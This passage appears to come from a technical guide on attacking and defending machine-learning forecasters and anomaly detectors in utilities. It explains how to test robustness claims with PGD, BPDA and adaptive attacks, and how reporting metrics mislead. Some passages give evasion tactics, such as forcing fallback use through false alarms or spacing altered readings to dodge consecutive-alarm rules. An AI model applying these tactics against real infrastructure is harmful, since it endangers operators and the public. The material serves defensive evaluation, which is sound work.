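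The utility can also use the fallback to cap the main forecast's influence. Suppose the fallback predicts 8,000 MW and the utility allows the main forecast to change this by at most 300 MW. If false temperatures lower the main forecast to 6,800 MW, the utility schedules 7,700 MW. If real demand is 8,100 MW, the utility is 400 MW short instead of 1,300 MW. Whatever the attacker does to the temperatures, the error can't exceed the fallback's error by more than 300 MW.

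The cap does harm when the main forecast is right and the fallback is wrong. If a sudden heatwave raises demand to 8,900 MW and the main forecast predicts it correctly, the cap still limits the schedule to 8,300 MW. A utility could ask a person to confirm any change beyond the cap instead of rejecting it automatically. An attacker could also trigger false alarms to force the utility to use the fallback on a day when it performs badly.

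CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. It warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually. Human confirmation adds little if the person sees only the false temperatures fed to the model. The guidance suggests training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as vibration or voltage readings or their own senses. The utility could, for example, show operators the second provider's forecast next to the first.

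An independent shutdown can enforce a clear physical limit without the model. In the testbed used by Urbina and colleagues, the tank overflowed at 1.1 m when an attacker under-reported its level. A float switch at 1.0 m, wired directly to the inlet valve, would stop the flow whatever level the main sensor reported. The switch must not share the main sensor, its controller or its network, or one intruder could disable both the shutdown and the normal controls. It protects only against overflow, so it wouldn't stop the attack that made the water too acidic.

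The guidance also recommends that operators test AI systems away from live equipment first, log the systems' inputs and outputs, and include adversarial inputs in threat models. Operators should also plan how to bypass or replace an AI system during an incident. They should push data out of the control network so that the AI system doesn't need permanent access to that network. The guidance is voluntary and sets no numerical limits for forecasts or sensor errors, so each operator has to work these out for its own process.

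## Testing a claim of robustness

Most defences come without a certificate of robustness, so the only way to judge them is to attack the defended model and measure how much its performance drops. An attack may fail only because its search missed an adversarial example that exists, so a good test runs several attacks in an order that helps distinguish a robust model from a weak attack.

### The order of the test

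A developer can run the whole test offline, on a copy of the model and recorded data:

1. Fix the budget in physical units, along with the channels, the timing and the attacker's knowledge, before seeing any results.
2. Measure the clean error on the windows that the attacks will use.
3. Measure the error under random noise of the same size.
4. Run white-box attacks.
5. Run black-box attacks, with queries and with a surrogate model.
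6. Repeat the attacks with the operator's input checks as constraints on the search.
7. Design an attack against the defence itself, and repeat.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists mistakes that had invalidated earlier tests, and most of these steps guard against one of them. The paper also warns against following any checklist mechanically, since a useless defence could satisfy every item.

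Random noise gives a baseline but can't replace an attack. Carlini and his co-authors suggest at least 10,000 random draws per input. If each draw moves all 24 of the toy forecaster's readings up or down by 1 °F, the worst of 10,000 draws typically shifts the forecast by about 360 MW, less than the 480 MW an attacker can cause. Random trials are also likely to miss rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

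FGSM alone is too weak for the white-box step. PGD is a better start, with at least ten random starting points and enough steps that doubling them no longer increases the damage. Adding BIM contributes little because it searches in almost the same way. A model trained on PGD examples also needs to be tested with a different kind of attack, because it may have learned to resist PGD in particular. Fink and colleagues fine-tuned their CERN classifier on PGD examples, which raised the share of test windows that withstood PGD from 79.4% to 86.2% without reducing clean accuracy, but some of that gain could be specific to PGD.

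Carlini and colleagues recommend using a surrogate model as similar to the target as possible for the surrogate attack, and suggest trying the target without its defence. That undefended model's gradients are intact, so the search can find strong perturbations that may also work on the defended model.

### How rounding defeats a gradient attack

Suppose the utility tries to defend the toy forecaster by rounding every temperature to the nearest whole degree. Moving a reading from 70.1 to 70.2 °F now has no effect. The slope of the forecast is zero almost everywhere, so FGSM leaves the readings unchanged. But raising all 24 readings from 70.4 to 70.6 °F makes each one round to 71 instead of 70, and the forecast rises by 480 MW. Without rounding, the same change would raise it by only 96 MW.

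The table compares several tests on this window, with a budget of 0.2 °F per reading and an attacker who wants a higher forecast.

| Test | Shift without rounding | Shift with rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, typical result | 11 MW up or down | 120 MW up |
| FGSM | 96 MW | 0 MW |
| PGD with a random start | 96 MW | About 120 MW, all from the random start |
| Queries 0.2 °F above and below each reading | 96 MW | 480 MW |
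| Gradient attack that ignores rounding when calculating slopes | 96 MW | 480 MW |

Rounding leaves the forecaster vulnerable but hides the slope that FGSM relies on, so a developer who ran only FGSM would wrongly report that rounding had made the forecaster immune. Averaged over temperatures with every possible decimal part, the largest upward shift in the forecast is 96 MW with or without rounding. Rounding only concentrates the shift in windows whose readings lie near a rounding boundary.

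The attack in the last row calculates the forecast from the rounded readings, but calculates the slopes as if rounding changed nothing. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced this technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), for image classifiers in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they made gradients useless for guiding an attack. The researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

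One of the seven, thermometer encoding, resembles the rounding example. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its developers reported 50% accuracy under attack, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 1% with BPDA, using about half the budget. When the developers combined the encoding with adversarial training, they reported 80% accuracy, which BPDA reduced to 30%. Adversarial training alone gave about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust.

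The original tests already contained a warning. Perturbations computed on a different model had cut the accuracy of the combined defence to 67%, although the white-box attack had left it at 80%. When a black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one, the white-box search must be at fault, and Athalye's group listed this among five signs of obfuscated gradients. The others are:

- a single-step attack beats an iterative one;
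- random sampling finds failures that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger budget does no more damage;
- an attack with no budget limit still fails.

Among forecasters, TimeMoE gave the same warning when a black-box attack outdid PGD.

A model without these five signs may still have obfuscated gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, where they also observed that researchers had begun to treat the signs as a sufficient test.

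Random defences can also mislead a search. If the model changes its input randomly at every run, the gradient from one run may be a poor guide to the next, so the attacker should average the gradient over many runs. One image defence randomly resized and padded its inputs, and its developers dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye's group carried out such an attack and reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Carlini's group suggests first fixing the randomness at one value. If the attack fails even then, the attack itself is probably faulty.

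### Attacks designed for the defence

Attackers design an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works. Only the threat model limits the attack. Limits on computing time don't count, because an attack that takes ten seconds instead of one still succeeds.

Carlini and his co-authors allow the defender to keep some information secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. The random signal in dynamic watermarking can meet both conditions if the operator generates it afresh. A fixed correction added to every forecast does not meet the second, since anyone who knows the underlying model can find the correction by subtracting the model's forecast from the published one.

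Adaptive attacks were almost absent from published tests in 2017, but by 2020 nearly every new defence came with one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had passed such a test, and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what its developers had claimed. Their attacks used known techniques and were consistently simpler than those the developers had tried. Some developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

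Another common fault was an objective that didn't match the attacker's goal. Suppose a detector monitors two channels and raises an alarm if either residual exceeds 5 °F, but an analyst sets the search to minimise the sum of the two residuals. Residuals of 6 and 0 °F, which trigger the alarm, then score better than residuals of 4 and 4 °F, which don't. Even with a perfect optimiser, the analyst would conclude that the detector had withstood the attack. Minimising the larger residual corrects this.

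A weak attack also does harm when developers use it for training. Many papers claimed that a new defence worked better when combined with adversarial training, but Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone.

Tramèr's group found that no single attack strategy worked on all thirteen defences, and concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. An off-the-shelf test suite can find faults in a sensor model, but for this reason can't establish that a new defence works. The analyst has to identify which part of the defence is supposed to stop the attack, then try to defeat that part.

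These early studies mainly concern image classifiers, but in their 2026 work on certificates for time shifts, Liu and colleagues still warn that adaptive attackers can often bypass defences that lack a proof of robustness.

### Putting the checks inside the search

If the utility checks its inputs, the attack must search only among readings that pass the check. For the toy forecaster with alternating weights, a rate limit of 0.5 °F per hour cut the worst shift from 480 to 120 MW. An analyst who ignores the limit would report 480 MW, and one who searches without it and then discards the perturbation that fails would report zero.

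The CERN tests show both errors. The software adds zeros to the front of short windows before classifying them, and no real signal can alter those zeros. When Fink's group let one attack change them, 71.6% of windows withstood it by the attack software's count. The group then ran the altered windows through the real processing and counted only valid failures, which raised the figure to 91.9%. When the search itself was barred from changing the zeros, the figure was 83.8%. The unrestricted attack made the network look too weak before the check and too strong after it, because the search had gone into alterations that couldn't occur.

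The same table gives reason to doubt the group's main result, that 79.4% of windows withstood the attack. When the attack instead treated the two radiation signals as independent, only 66.9% withstood it, even after the validity check. Either the check failed to enforce the link between the signals, or the main attack missed many valid failures.

### Errors in measuring forecasts

Averaging the error over all time steps, including unaltered ones, understates the damage an attack does where it changes the data. If a forecaster is normally wrong by 100 MW and an attack adds 480 MW to the error in one hour out of ten, the average error is 148 MW over all hours but 580 MW in the altered hours. Measuring only the altered hours, as Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues did, avoids this, but a report must then also give the error for those same hours without the attack.

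Averaging each attack separately also understates the risk. Suppose one attack shifts forecasts for hot days by 480 MW and forecasts for mild days by 50 MW, while another does the reverse. If both kinds of day are equally common, each attack averages 265 MW. An attacker who has both can choose the more damaging one each day and average 480 MW. Carlini's group therefore recommends taking the most damaging result for each input before averaging.

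A curve of error against attack budget is more informative than the error at one budget. It shows whether error rises steadily with the budget, as it should, and where it first exceeds the utility's reserve. Readers who disagree with the chosen budget can also look up the error at another.

### Errors in scoring detectors

Some scoring schemes use point adjustment, which credits a detector with finding a whole anomaly if it flags a single step of it. Hojjati and Armanfard, who developed the ARTA detector, write that this practice substantially inflated results in the field. Suppose a 100-hour record contains a 20-hour disturbance, and a detector flags one of those 20 hours and two normal ones. Its recall is 5% and its F1 is 0.09. Point adjustment raises recall to 100% and F1 to 0.95.

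Random guessing can score well under this scheme. A detector that flags 5% of hours at random has a 64% chance of flagging at least one hour of a 20-hour disturbance. If readings came every minute and it flagged 5% of them, at least one hit would be almost certain. The scheme can also make a successful concealment attack look like a failure, because silencing 19 of 20 alarms doesn't change the adjusted score.

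Counting every step separately can understate a detector's usefulness, since one alarm may be enough to alert an operator. A test should therefore report recall per step, the share of disturbances that raised no alarm, and the delay before the first alarm.

#### When most alarms are false

When attacks are rare, most alarms are false, as with the detector that caught 90% of altered windows and flagged 5% of clean ones. The table applies the same rates to a year of hourly readings, of which an attacker has altered 1%.

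| | Readings | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | 88 | 90% | 79 |
| Clean | 8,672 | 5% | 434 |
| Total | 8,760 | | 513 |

Only 79 of the 513 alarms, or 15%, are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

On a test set in which half of the readings are altered, 95% of the same detector's alarms are correct and its F1 is 0.92, compared with 0.26 over the year. A report should therefore recalculate precision for the share of altered readings that the operator expects, which will usually be far below half.

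Accuracy is also a poor summary. This detector classifies 95% of the year's readings correctly, but one that never raises an alarm would get 99% right. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner similarly note that a detector with 60% accuracy can be very useful if it never flags clean inputs, or useless if it flags many of them.

Waiting for several alarms in a row can reduce false alarms. If hourly false alarms are independent, three in a row would occur only about once a year, while a continuous 88-hour attack would almost certainly trigger three in a row within a day. But false alarms tend to cluster, for example during a heatwave, and an attacker who knew the rule could leave every third reading unaltered to avoid three consecutive alarms.

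A claim that an attack is hard to notice depends on the detector used to test it. The INTARG tests used only a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). Athalye's group had already found that LID missed perturbed images that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence, even when the attacker had not tried to evade LID. The low scores in the INTARG tests may therefore reflect a weak detector as much as a stealthy attack.

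### What a credible report states

NIST's 2025 taxonomy is voluntary guidance and sets no pass mark. Vassilev and colleagues note that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences and call for testing defences against strong adaptive attacks.

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 15 will require providers of those systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to state the accuracy and its metrics in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. The article doesn't define "appropriate" numerically or prescribe a test.

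The high-risk category includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A model that helps stop a tank from overflowing could qualify, but a load forecaster used only to schedule generators probably wouldn't. The Act's recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity.

Whatever the legal position, a reader can judge a claim of robustness only if the report states:

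- the budget in physical units, its measure of size, and the channels and times it covers;
- what the attacker knows, including the defence and the input checks, and what stays secret;
- the clean error, including the clean error on the steps that the attack altered;
- the error under random noise of the same size;
- each attack's objective, number of steps, step size and starting points, with evidence that more steps didn't help;
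- how the adaptive attack targets each part of the defence;
- the worst result for each window over all attacks, at several budgets;
- for a detector, the recall per step, the disturbances missed entirely, the delay before the first alarm and the expected number of false alarms per week;
- where to find the code and the exact model tested.

The last item saves more work than it may seem to. Carlini and his co-authors report that rebuilding the defences in the 2018 study took five times as long as testing them.
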